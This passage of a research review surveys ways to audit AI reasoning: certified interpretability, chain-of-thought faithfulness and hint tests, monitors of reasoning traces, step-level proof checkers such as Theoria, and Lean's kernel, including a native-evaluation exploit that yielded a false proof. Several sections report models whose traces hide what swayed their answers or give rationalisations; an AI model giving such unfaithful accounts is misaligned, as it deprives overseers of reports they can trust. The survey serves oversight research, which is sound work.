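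Somani also verified circuits for both tasks in a model with about 8,000 parameters, using 128 inputs per task. When Somani installed programs in this model and retrained it, the model at first recovered its accuracy by bypassing them. Reading the programs and checking the answers would have given the wrong idea of how the model worked, so it is important to test that each connection is necessary.

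### Attention near a single input

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, leave the model unchanged and prove a more limited kind of result. For a given prompt, they check whether an attention head still gives the most weight to the same token when every number in the tokens' initial vectors can change by up to ε.

The researchers tested this on two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had found that both heads attend to a previous copy of the current word. On 60 prompts, the first head did this every time and the second did it on 36. With ε at 0.0005, they could certify the first head on all 60 prompts but the second on only one, so two heads with the same label can differ greatly in stability.

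Neither head passed at ε = 0.002, which is still a very small change. Zhang and colleagues estimate that values of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certified region contains no other actual prompt. The proof shows that the head's behaviour holds under tiny numerical changes, but not that it would hold if the prompt were reworded.

The first-layer results are fully proven. For deeper layers, the researchers approximate the earlier layers and estimate the error by sampling, with a safety margin of 1.5 or 2. They searched for counterexamples in 450 cases and found none. This is encouraging, but an error estimated from samples gives less assurance than a proven bound. Computing time also rises quickly. On GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, the method took about 2,700 seconds per sample and certified 41.1% of cases, although a search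 for counterexamples found none in 90.9%.

### What "The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability" rules out

The one formal proposition in Ladner and Althoff's paper states that their algorithm is sound. If the algorithm certifies a limit δ for a box of activations, then everywhere in that box, a sparse autoencoder or similar stand-in differs from the part of the model it replaces by at most δ in each coordinate. The paper contains no impossibility result, though its title suggests one, so it doesn't show that better stand-ins are impossible.

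The pessimistic evidence comes from experiments by Ladner and Althoff, who took the activations produced by replacing one word with a synonym and searched the region between them for points that changed the autoencoder's strongest features. In the worst layer of GPT-2, only about 8 or 9 of the top 20 features remained on average. These points needn't correspond to real sentences, so the result exaggerates what an attacker could do with synonyms alone. The model's own next-token prediction also changed for 21% of the single-word replacements, and a faithful stand-in for the model should reflect some of that instability.

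Training an autoencoder with verification in mind reduced the proven limit on its error by about 90% in one layer of GPT-2. Even so, only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features could be proven to stay in the top 20. The proofs cover each layer separately, within boxes drawn around sampled activations. Extending them to the whole model would require showing that every output from one layer's box falls inside the next layer's box, and the boxes are still too small for that. An auditor can therefore use these proofs to find unreliable layers, but not yet to trace a feature from the prompt to the answer.

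### Typical-case estimates

Gross and colleagues suggest giving up worst-case guarantees and settling for what they call typical-case heuristic guarantees. They point to work by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, who propose treating quantities as independent until someone finds a reason to think they are related. This approach would give an estimate of about 0.3 for the 1,000 small errors above, instead of a bound of 10. If someone later found that many of the errors had the same sign, the estimate would go up.

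Two of the verifiers in the competition, NNV and n2v, already offer a different kind of probabilistic guarantee through conformal prediction. This method runs the network on a sample of inputs and uses the results to set a range that should contain the output for a new input with a stated probability, such as 99%. It scales better to large networks because it doesn't track bounds through every layer. The guarantee assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the sample, and an attacker can break that assumption.

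A heuristic estimate uses the network's structure, so it might reveal a risk too rare to appear in any sample. But its accuracy depends on finding the relationships within the network that affect the risk. Suppose a system gives a dangerous answer only if two safeguards fail together, and each fails on one input in 1,000. Both fail on one input in a million if the failures are independent, but on one in 1,000, the worst case, if they fail on the same inputs. An auditor who can't prove independence could report both figures and look for inputs that defeat both safeguards.

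## Whether written reasoning reports the computation behind an answer

An auditor who can't prove anything from a model's weights may still be able to read its reasoning trace. The auditor can check from the text alone whether the argument in the trace is valid. The trace's faithfulness, the degree to which it matches the computation that produced the answer, also depends on what happened inside the network.

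A trace's validity does not determine whether it is faithful. Suppose a model writes that 17 × 4 = 68 and 17 × 20 = 340, adds the two and answers 408. If the network had already recalled 408 and would have given that answer whatever it wrote, the trace is valid but unfaithful, because the working did not affect the answer. Suppose instead that the model writes 58 for 17 × 4 and answers 398. If the network carried 1 instead of 2 and then added 58 to 340, the trace is invalid but faithful, because it accurately records how the network reached the wrong answer.

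Probes and interventions can test parts of a model's written account of how it reached an answer, but nobody can yet read the whole computation behind a large model's answer. Researchers therefore change the question or the written reasoning and check whether the model behaves as they would expect from that reasoning.

### Planting a hint

In a hint experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without an added clue, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C when given the clue, they assume the clue influenced it and check whether its written reasoning mentions the clue.

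As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and others showed in 2023 that models followed hints in their prompts without mentioning them. In 2025, Chen and others found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions and found that they acknowledged hints at rates from 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). The rate depended more on a model's family and training than on its size.

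These rates are rough, partly because three automatic methods of deciding whether a trace acknowledges a hint gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. Young also ran the models through an online service at temperature zero, where answers can still vary from run to run. Some answers may therefore have changed by chance, and a trace that doesn't mention the hint in those cases isn't unfaithful.

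An auditor who sees only the visible answer can miss signs of a hint's influence that appear in the trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, the trace contained words related to the hint but the visible answer did not. In 11.8%, neither contained such words. Even a mention of the hint isn't a full account, since a model could note that a professor favors C and then give an unrelated reason for choosing it.

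### Editing the trace

If an answer depends on the reasoning trace, corrupting the trace should affect the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) identified the point in each trace at which the text so far was enough to reproduce the final answer, then corrupted 20% of the text either before or after that point. The small open model gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 61% of runs when the corruption came before the point and in 95% when it came after. The later text often included steps in which the model appeared to question or recheck its answer. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a line such as "let me check that" records a check that could have changed the result.

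*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a similar test on single steps. The researchers substituted text from other problems for steps they had flagged as having little influence, and accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with about 2 points when they replaced other steps. On one logic benchmark, where each step depends closely on earlier ones, accuracy fell by 8.8 points when they replaced the flagged steps, so whether such steps are necessary can depend on the task.

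If a model gives the same answer after its reasoning trace is corrupted, that doesn't prove it ignored the trace, because it may have detected and corrected the error. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models still reached correct answers after researchers removed the question and left only the corrupted trace.

A trace can also shape an answer without the model reporting it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted made-up reasons into traces, such as a reason for leaving Einstein out of an answer. The insertions changed the outputs, but the models usually didn't mention them when asked to explain their answers.

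### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that hint tests become less informative as models improve, because fewer hints fool them. Their alternative starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. It has four steps:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
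2. The researchers pick another patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two features, such as age.
3. A second model, the predictor, guesses what the first model will answer for this patient, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers, and the researchers check both guesses.

If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ is its accuracy with it, the normalised simulatability gain is

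NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

The NSG is the net share of the predictor's errors that the explanations remove. For GPT-5.2, the predictor's accuracy rose from 72.50% to 82.05%, so the NSG was 0.0955/0.2750, or about 35%. A negative score means the explanations made the predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Explanations written for users scored between 11% and 37%, and the researchers reached the same conclusions with reasoning traces. People can also be the predictors, as in Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026).

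Most of this gain doesn't depend on self-knowledge. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the average scores for the five families were 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the model's own explanations. Self-knowledge may account for the difference of 2 to 4 points.

Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong guess. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would avoid intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

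In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) applied the formula to the traces of three small reasoning models and got scores of 30% to 38%. After they trained the models to write shorter traces, the score fell in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the models had become less consistent, which makes any explanation a worse guide to their answers. Before training, one model diagnosed diabetes almost entirely from a patient's glucose level and named glucose as the deciding factor in its traces. After one version of the training, it still emphasised glucose in its traces, but its answers followed the glucose level less reliably, and the score on that task fell from 77% to 12%.

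A good score on this measure doesn't mean that traces show an auditor which facts would reverse a decision. In the same study, seeing the trace made the predictors 2 to 3 points less accurate when the changed question led the original models to change their answers. The overall gain therefore came from cases in which the answer stayed the same. This fits a finding by Mayne and colleagues that predictors without an explanation expect too many changes.

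An auditor who can rerun the model can look for those facts by experiment. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the range of values returned by the function call randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, instead of 2 to 11, in 26 of 30 responses. After the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names probably caused it.

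Karvonen and colleagues also gave a predictor three tools that read the model's activations. None of the tools helped it predict the effect of such edits better than it could from the conversation alone. Karvonen and colleagues also cite a method for training models to explain themselves that gained 35 points in hint tests but only 2 on more general questions, which is a reason not to rely on hint tests alone.

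### Four properties that need separate evidence

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four properties that people often run together:

| Property | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | An observer can see some of the reasoning | Access to a trace |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The trace reflects the computation behind the answer | Activations that encode a step and affect the answer |
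| Mechanistic localisability | A compact part of the network controls the behaviour | Interventions on that part with predictable effects |
| Behavioural monitorability | A given monitor can detect the behaviour | Better accuracy on new cases than a simple baseline |

In their first case study, the model DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in code. Probes on its activations could detect whether a trace identified a flaw, but classifiers given only the text did about as well. The researchers then suppressed the activation direction the probe had used, which changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases. Suppressing random directions changed it in 5 to 11. This is some evidence that the written step corresponded to something inside the model that affected its answer, although the result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051).

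A jury of three OpenAI models failed to judge the analyses reliably, even when given the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer. It matched the human label (correct, partially correct or incorrect) 42% of the time, while always choosing "correct" would have scored 53%. In one case, the jury accepted a false claim that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory to copy it. The function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character, so the program reserves enough memory.

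The other case study had the opposite result. The researchers added a remark that an expert favoured a wrong answer, and a GPT-5.4 monitor correctly judged in all 22 test cases whether the model had been swayed. They then ran seven tests in which they copied activations from a run without the remark into a run with it, but none identified a part of the network that controlled the effect. Most traces mentioned the expert, but this didn't show that they described how the remark had influenced the model.

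The monitor's success is weak evidence that the traces are useful, because checking whether the final answer was the expert's option worked equally well. The failed search doesn't show that the traces were unfaithful, since the effect may be spread across the network. Both studies are small, and Li and colleagues accept that newer models would probably make better monitors. But a better monitor could still succeed by using only the answer, so its success wouldn't show that the traces are faithful.

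### When a model needs its written steps

The case for reading traces is stronger for long tasks. A standard language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence before it writes something down. If a task needs more steps, the model has to write intermediate results and read them back, so the trace becomes part of the computation. According to Li and colleagues, Emmons and others distinguish such traces from rationalisations, and argue that monitorability matters more than faithfulness for catching bad behaviour as it happens.

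In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained some small models on school maths problems paired with reasoning traces from other problems, so these models always wrote irrelevant traces. The models still solved nearly every problem with up to four operations. With fifteen operations, they solved only 20%, compared with 99% for a model trained on proper traces.

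The same experiments also support the objection that a model can need the tokens it writes even if they don't form a valid argument. A model trained on lightly shuffled traces was about as accurate as the normal one, even on problems longer than any in its training, although none of its traces passed a check of the steps. But the researchers trained this model to write scrambled text, so the result shows what is possible, not how commercial models work. They also stress that they didn't measure faithfulness.

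Barez and others object to treating traces as explanations at all. Li and colleagues report that Barez's group found about 25% of the papers it surveyed took written reasoning as evidence that a model is interpretable, which a coherent text doesn't establish. One reply is that an imperfect trace can still help a monitor, and tests on recent models support this reply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, describes tests in which monitors answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. Monitors that could read the trace did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final outputs.

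But the monitors generally did worse with Astra's traces than with those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra's were shorter and more often nearly empty. In health questions where the prompt included a patient's opinion, even long traces were less revealing. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the traces contained what looked like an independent reason. Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did, however. Shorter traces don't always hide such influences. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that their models mostly kept acknowledging them unless the traces were very heavily compressed.

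The argument from long tasks also weakens as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the set of tasks Astra can complete without a trace "is greatly expanded". Press reports attributed the expansion to a "looped transformer" design, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed.

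### What developers could disclose

Davies and Bearman want developers to report five things about each major model:

| Question | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Does the model still need written reasoning? | Access to raw traces and details of the architecture for qualified outsiders |
| Can a person follow it? | A legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| Does it reflect the computation? | Scores on several faithfulness tests |
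| Does monitoring catch harmful behaviour? | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses |
| Does the trace help? | The monitor's results with and without it |

Some researchers recommend several faithfulness tests because each detects a different problem. Hint tests can reveal justifications that a model wrote to fit an answer it had already reached. Damaging the reasoning trace shows whether the answer depends on it. If rewording the trace without changing its meaning lowers performance, the exact wording was carrying information that a reader wouldn't notice.

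Davies and Bearman audited disclosures up to mid-October 2026 and found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reported all five, although at least one of the companies had reported each of the five. The companies use different tests, so their results are hard to compare, and outsiders can't reproduce the scores without the raw traces.

Li and colleagues propose that, for each claim, researchers name the property they claim and the material they examined, then mark each link between computation, trace, answer and monitor as supported, unsupported or assumed. In their example, a university audits a tutoring assistant using the evidence from the expert-remark study. The university could use the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but it couldn't present the trace to students as an account of how the assistant reached its answer.

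## Checking an informal argument one change at a time

The easiest way to check whether a written argument is valid is to ask another language model to score it, for example 0.9 out of 1. This works for any subject, but it only checks plausibility. As Saldivar and Slivinski point out, a score doesn't record which premise each step used or whether an extra assumption entered. An auditor who doubts the 0.9 has no particular step to challenge. Saldivar and Slivinski also cite research showing that such scores shift with the length of an answer, its position among the alternatives and the wording of the prompt.

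Model judges also miss errors in long proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that Google's Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, graded olympiad proofs with only 50% accuracy. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) reports that such grading is still difficult and the verdicts are unstable. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) had a model judge each of 21 research-level proofs as a whole. The model found the errors in 8 of the 10 invalid proofs. The two it missed contained false mathematics that was unfamiliar to the model and looked rigorous.

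A process reward model gives a score at each step of an argument. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines it as a classifier that reads the question and the steps so far, and estimates the probability that they contain an error. The score covers all the steps so far because an early error affects every step after it. Developers use the scores to train reasoning models and to choose between candidate solutions. The scores can help locate an error, but they don't identify a missing premise. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that these models often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps. One cause is the training data, since even a failed solution usually has many correct steps before its first error.

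### Writing the argument as a series of states

In Saldivar and Slivinski's system, Theoria, one model answers the question and another, the formaliser, rewrites the answer as a witness, a structured record that lets a judge check each step on its own. The witness starts with a state S₀, which lists the unknown answer ("ANSWER = ?") and facts from the question. Each later state Sᵢ comes with evidence eᵢ for the change from the state before. The evidence must be one of three types:

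- A citation names a theorem, definition or rule. The source must exist and apply to the case, and the step can't claim more than the source supplies.
- A computation is arithmetic, algebra or another operation with a fixed result.
- A fact given in the problem must appear in the problem's text or notation. If it merely follows from the text, the step needs a citation or computation instead.

Let Δ(Sᵢ₋₁, Sᵢ) be the set of changes in meaning between two states, such as claims that the step adds, removes or strengthens. Let L(eᵢ) be the set of changes that the evidence licenses, given the previous state and the question. The step is acceptable if

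Δ(Sᵢ₋₁, Sᵢ) ⊆ L(eᵢ).

The evidence must account for every change, and any condition the evidence depends on must already be in the previous state. A step can therefore fail even if its new claim is true. People don't normally write this strictly. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) points out that a human derivation can reach its target even though some of its steps don't follow from the premises cited for them.

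### Dividing by a number that might be zero

Suppose a question asks for every real number x such that x² = 3x. The model divides both sides by x and answers 3. It has missed x = 0, which also satisfies the equation. The formaliser might write the argument like this:

| State | Contents | Evidence for the change |
|---|---|---|
| S₀ | ANSWER = ?; x is a real number; x² = 3x | None; a judge compares this state with the question |
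| S₁ | ANSWER = ?; x is a real number; x = 3 | Computation: divide both sides by x |
| S₂ | ANSWER = 3; x is a real number; x = 3 | Computation: substitute the value of x |

The only change from S₀ to S₁ is that x = 3 replaces x² = 3x. Dividing by x licenses that change only if x isn't 0, and S₀ doesn't contain this condition. The change is therefore not in L(e₁), and the judge should reject the step.

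The formaliser could try adding "x ≠ 0" as a separate step, but that step would need evidence too. The condition isn't in the question, and no theorem or calculation can supply it, because one of the solutions is 0. A valid repair is to rewrite the equation as x(x − 3) = 0 and cite the rule that a product is zero only if one of its factors is. This gives "x = 0 or x = 3". If the question had been limited to positive solutions, 3 would have been the right answer, but the witness would still need a step from "x > 0" to "x ≠ 0" before the division.

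Saldivar and Slivinski prove a general version of this result. If a step relies on a hidden premise, either the premise appears in the new state without a licence or the state is incomplete. A correct judge would reject the step in both cases.

But the proof assumes a correct judge. The judge is a language model, not a program, and it has to compare the two states, work out what has changed (Δ) and decide whether the evidence covers it. In the example, "x ≠ 0" appears nowhere in the witness, so the judge still has to know that division requires it. The format helps because the judge only has to check one division instead of the whole solution.

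### Strict judges and harmless omissions

Theoria uses a different judge for each type of evidence. One redoes calculations from scratch, another checks that cited sources exist and apply, and a third checks that facts treated as given appear in the question. The judges are warned in their prompts that language models invent things and instructed to look for errors.

Strict checking can reject good arguments, because they leave things out too. Sun's method makes a model spell out the justification for each step before accepting it. It rejected all 10 invalid proofs but failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid ones. In one of these, specialists take it for granted that the groups in question are linear, meaning that matrices can represent their elements. The model lacked this convention and did not accept the unstated assumption.

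Theoria has another model review each rejection and override it only if every objection is trivial. The system can add a convention as an explicit premise if specialists would assume it by default, a published source supports it, and it fully answers the objection. These exceptions make the system usable, but they also create new ways for it to fail. For example, the reviewer may dismiss a real error as pedantry. If objections remain after a limited number of repairs, Theoria does not certify the answer.

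### Two ways to miss an error

Saldivar and Slivinski distinguish errors that the format fails to expose from errors that it exposes but the judge overlooks:

P(miss) = P(not exposed) + P(exposed) × P(judge misses it | exposed)

Suppose that 20% of errors leave no visible sign and a judge overlooks 10% of the others. The judge then misses 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 28% of all errors. If a better format reduces the share of errors with no visible sign to 5%, the same judge misses 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5%. A better judge would reduce only the second term, which counts the visible errors the judge overlooks.

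The researchers predicted that Theoria's format would help most with hidden premises and invented citations. They expected little benefit for arithmetic errors, because a wrong number is just as visible in ordinary prose, or for misapplications of a real theorem, because the judge needs the same knowledge to notice them in either format.

The test of this prediction used 95 machine-generated arguments from 15 subjects, each with one planted error. GPT-5.5, with access to web search, judged each argument both as a whole and step by step in Theoria's format.

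| Planted error | Caught by Theoria | Caught by whole-argument judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 29 of 32 | 20 of 32 |
| Invented citation | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Arithmetic error | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Misapplied theorem | 13 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Total | 90 of 95 (94.7%) | 79 of 95 (83.2%) |

Theoria caught 12 errors that the whole-argument judge missed, and the judge caught one that Theoria missed. A difference this large is unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0017). Most of the gain came from arguments with hidden premises. The gain for invented citations was only two arguments, which is too few to establish much.

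The test also included 15 sound arguments, but the paper doesn't report how many of them either method rejected. This matters because a judge that rejected everything would catch all 95 errors. In a smaller test with 24 handmade errors, Theoria caught all of them and the whole-argument judge caught 22. Neither ended up rejecting any of the sound arguments in that test, but there were only six.

The comparison also changed several things at once. Theoria's judges saw the states before and after each step, considered one step at a time and had specialised prompts. The result supports the combination but doesn't show how much the rule about changes contributes. No one designed the errors to fool these judges, as a dishonest author might.

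Barkallah and colleagues have a model rewrite a proof as modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and proof, and then check one module at a time. For any given share of false alarms among the model's objections, this found more errors than judging the whole proof at once, on both olympiad and research-level mathematics. In one olympiad proof, a lemma showed that a set can't contain both d and −d, but a later step used it as if it showed that all the nonzero members have the same sign, which is a much stronger claim. The judge caught the difference when it compared the step with its stated premises. Rewriting can introduce mistakes, so a model also compares the new version with the original and corrects it.

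### What certification adds

Saldivar and Slivinski also ran Theoria on 185 questions from a checked subset of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. Theoria certified 105 answers, and 96 of them matched the answer key, a precision of 91.4%.

Some of those failures may be errors in the answer key. Four AI judges reviewed the nine cases and consistently sided with Theoria on two and with the key on one, but reached no consistent verdict on the other six. The paper also reports a "favorable" precision of 100%, which counts all nine answers as defensible. That figure conflicts with the one case where the judges consistently sided with the key.

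With 105 certified answers, the 95% confidence interval for the precision runs from 84.5% to 95.4%. A certified answer is therefore much less certain than a proof. Mathematics accounts for 73 of the 105 answers and physics for only five, so the test gives little evidence about most other subjects.

The model that supplied the answers got 83.8% of the 185 questions right by itself. Certification roughly halved the error rate among the answers it accepted, but it declined 80 questions, 58 of which the model had answered correctly.

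Judging whole arguments worked about as well. Of the 105 answers that each of two such judges scored highest, 92.4% were correct for one judge and 93.3% for the other. These differences could easily be due to chance. With no limit on abstentions, one of the judges, Claude Opus, certified 148 answers, of which 14 were wrong. An auditor would therefore choose Theoria mainly for the witness, which shows the exact step to examine when an answer turns out to be wrong.

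The methods may also work well together because they tend to fail on different questions. Opus and Theoria shared only two errors among the 14 questions that at least one of them got wrong. This count is approximate because the paper's two lists of Theoria's errors don't fully agree. Of the 77 answers that both certified, 74 were correct.

Theoria did better on 65 graduate-level science questions from another benchmark, GPQA Diamond. It certified 34 answers, and 33 of them were correct. In organic chemistry it certified only 7 of 22 answers, probably because a multi-step synthesis is hard to write as a series of licensed changes.

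### Errors that pass every step

Suppose the question is how many ways there are to choose at most two of five books. The answer is 1 + 5 + 10 = 16. If S₀ has "at least two" instead, the total is 10 + 10 + 5 + 1 = 26, even if every later citation and calculation is correct. Only comparing S₀ with the question can catch the mistake. Theoria's judge would probably notice this one, but it could miss a subtler misreading if it reads the question the same way the formaliser did.

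A word can also change its meaning between steps. Suppose one state cites a trial for "Drug D is effective", meaning that it lowers blood pressure. The next cites a guideline for "Patients on effective drugs live longer", where "effective" means preventing strokes. The third concludes that patients on drug D live longer. Both sources exist and support their sentences, and the conclusion seems to follow. But the change from lowering blood pressure to preventing strokes needed a licence, and no state shows it because the word stayed the same.

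Replacing "effective" with its definition in each state would expose the problem, but someone has to suspect the word first. A checker that is given only the witness can't detect an error that doesn't show up there, however capable it is. To find such an error, the auditor has to go back to the question and the sources.

### Who decides that a step is licensed

In Theoria, language models decide whether to accept each step. Other designs from 2026 leave some of these decisions to ordinary programs, which apply a rule the same way every time.

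*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) checks different types of reasoning step in different ways. One model extracts the facts and constraints from the question without seeing the reasoning, so it can't leave out a constraint to make a bad argument look valid. Another model translates the reasoning into a structured format. A program then redoes the calculations it can execute, and a language model judges the deductions. The program handled 80.7% of the checks on calculation steps for problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, but only 2.8% for puzzles about family relationships. In a separate test on school mathematics, the system wrongly accepted 9.7% of faulty solutions and wrongly rejected 11.4% of sound ones.

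*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) translates each step into formal logic and passes it to a solver, Z3, which accepts the step if the premises can't all be true while the conclusion is false. However, the same small language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes the formulas and judges any background assumptions. If it added "x ≠ 0" as an assumption, Z3 would accept the division by x, so the outcome would depend on whether the model rejected its own assumption.

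If a step still fails after the permitted retries, LogicTrack continues with its highest-scoring version, so a finished argument may contain unverified steps. When GPT-4o-mini also did the reasoning, the method raised the share of problems with a correct answer and no unverified steps from 21.5% to 46.6%.

Anantharangachar (2026), in *Theorem-Grounded Execution Ontologies for Interpretable Machine Reasoning*, replaces the judge with conditions that a program can check. The system assigns each problem to a family of theorems, such as group theory, which determines the available moves, called operators. Each operator a has a set of preconditions, pre(a), and a list of the facts it adds and removes. The program can apply the operator in state s only if

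pre(a) ⊆ s.

An operator for dividing by x should have "x ≠ 0" as a precondition, so the program would block the division in S₀. The program also checks after each move that the new state meets further conditions. The sequence of states and operators forms an execution graph, which an auditor can replay.

This moves the decision to whoever or whatever writes the preconditions. Some come from predefined templates, and the system generates others for each problem. If the template for division left out "x ≠ 0", the program would approve the same invalid step every time.

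The system's results are also hard to interpret. It assigned a theorem family to 99.9% of problems adapted from the multiple-choice exam MMLU, but carried out at least one valid transition in only 42.4%. Yet the reported rate of reaching the goal was 100%, so "reaching the goal" can't always require valid steps. When Anantharangachar switched off one of the main checks on new states, none of the three reported measures changed.

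## What a proof checker establishes

In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small program called the kernel applies fixed rules to the whole proof, then accepts or rejects it. It doesn't rely on a language model to judge whether a step is allowed. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The rules are the same whether a mathematician or an AI system wrote the proof, so an auditor doesn't need to know how the author found it.

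### A statement, a proof term and a kernel

This is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem product : 17 * 24 = 408 := by
  rfl
```

The first line names the theorem and states it. The second line is a tactic, a command that builds a proof. This tactic uses the rule that everything equals itself to produce a proof term, or proof object, which records the argument in Lean's basic logical language. The kernel computes that both sides are 408 and accepts the term. With 398 in place of 408, the tactic would fail, and the kernel would also reject any term written by hand. According to Lean's documentation, bugs in tactics don't threaten soundness, because the kernel checks the terms that tactics produce.

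The kernel's rules come from type theory, in which every expression has a type, such as "natural number". Bertrand Russell introduced type theory after finding a paradox in the set of all sets that aren't members of themselves. Hales explains that trying to write down such a set in type theory is a syntax error. In Lean, a statement is also a type, and its proofs are the expressions of that type. To check a proof, the kernel checks that the proof has the statement as its type.

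The faulty step from x² = 3x to x = 3 cancels x from both sides without showing that x ≠ 0. Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, contains a theorem that if a ≠ 0 and a × b = a × c, then b = c. It works like a function with two inputs, a proof that a ≠ 0 and a proof that a × b = a × c. To cancel x from x × x = x × 3 with this theorem, the author has to supply a proof that x ≠ 0. If the author supplies a proof of something else, the types don't match and the kernel rejects the term. The kernel only has to compare types to catch the error, whereas Theoria's judge had to recognize that dividing by x requires x ≠ 0.

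### Axioms and "sorry"

Every proof rests on axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. Lean has three standard ones. Roughly, two statements are equal if each implies the other, one can choose an object from any collection that isn't empty, and one can treat related objects as equal by grouping them together.

Authors can add their own axioms. Lean's documentation warns that an axiom can make even a false statement provable, and that Lean can't check whether new axioms are consistent. If someone declares 17 × 24 = 398 as an axiom, the kernel will accept it in later proofs.

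The placeholder "sorry", which marks a gap that the author means to fill later, does something similar. *The Math Is Haunted*, overreacted's introduction to Lean for programmers, at first gives only "sorry" as the proof of 2 = 2, and Lean accepts this. Lean would also accept "sorry" as the proof of a false statement such as 17 × 24 = 398.

Lean's editor puts two blue check marks next to a theorem when the kernel has accepted its proof. The marks disappear if the proof itself contains `sorry`, but not if it relies on another theorem that does. To find such gaps, a reader can run the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom behind a theorem, including those it inherits from other theorems. A gap appears in the list as `sorryAx`.

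### What else has to be correct

The trusted base for a Lean proof includes:

- **The logic and the axioms.** If they contradict each other, every statement has a proof.
- **The kernel.** A programming mistake could make it skip a check.
- **The compiler and runtime.** The compiler turns the kernel's source code into a working program. The runtime manages its memory and handles arithmetic on very large numbers.
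- **The hardware.** A memory fault could change the verdict.

The reader also has to know that the formal statement says what its author meant, which the kernel can't check.

Some proofs add to this base. To save time on a long calculation, an author can use native evaluation, in which Lean runs compiled code and accepts the result as an axiom instead of having the kernel do the calculation. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, September 2026) used this to produce a very short false proof. Lean has a function that cuts a piece out of a string of text. If the piece starts extremely far beyond the end of the string, the function's definition gives an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Ilunga could therefore prove that the same piece was both empty and not empty, a contradiction from which any statement follows.

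The kernel wasn't at fault here, and `#print axioms` listed an extra axiom from native evaluation. Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory problem about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch within five days.

### The false disproof of July 2026

Two months earlier, on 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a false AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The disproof contained no "sorry" and no suspicious axiom, and it passed both Lean's kernel and a slightly old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust.

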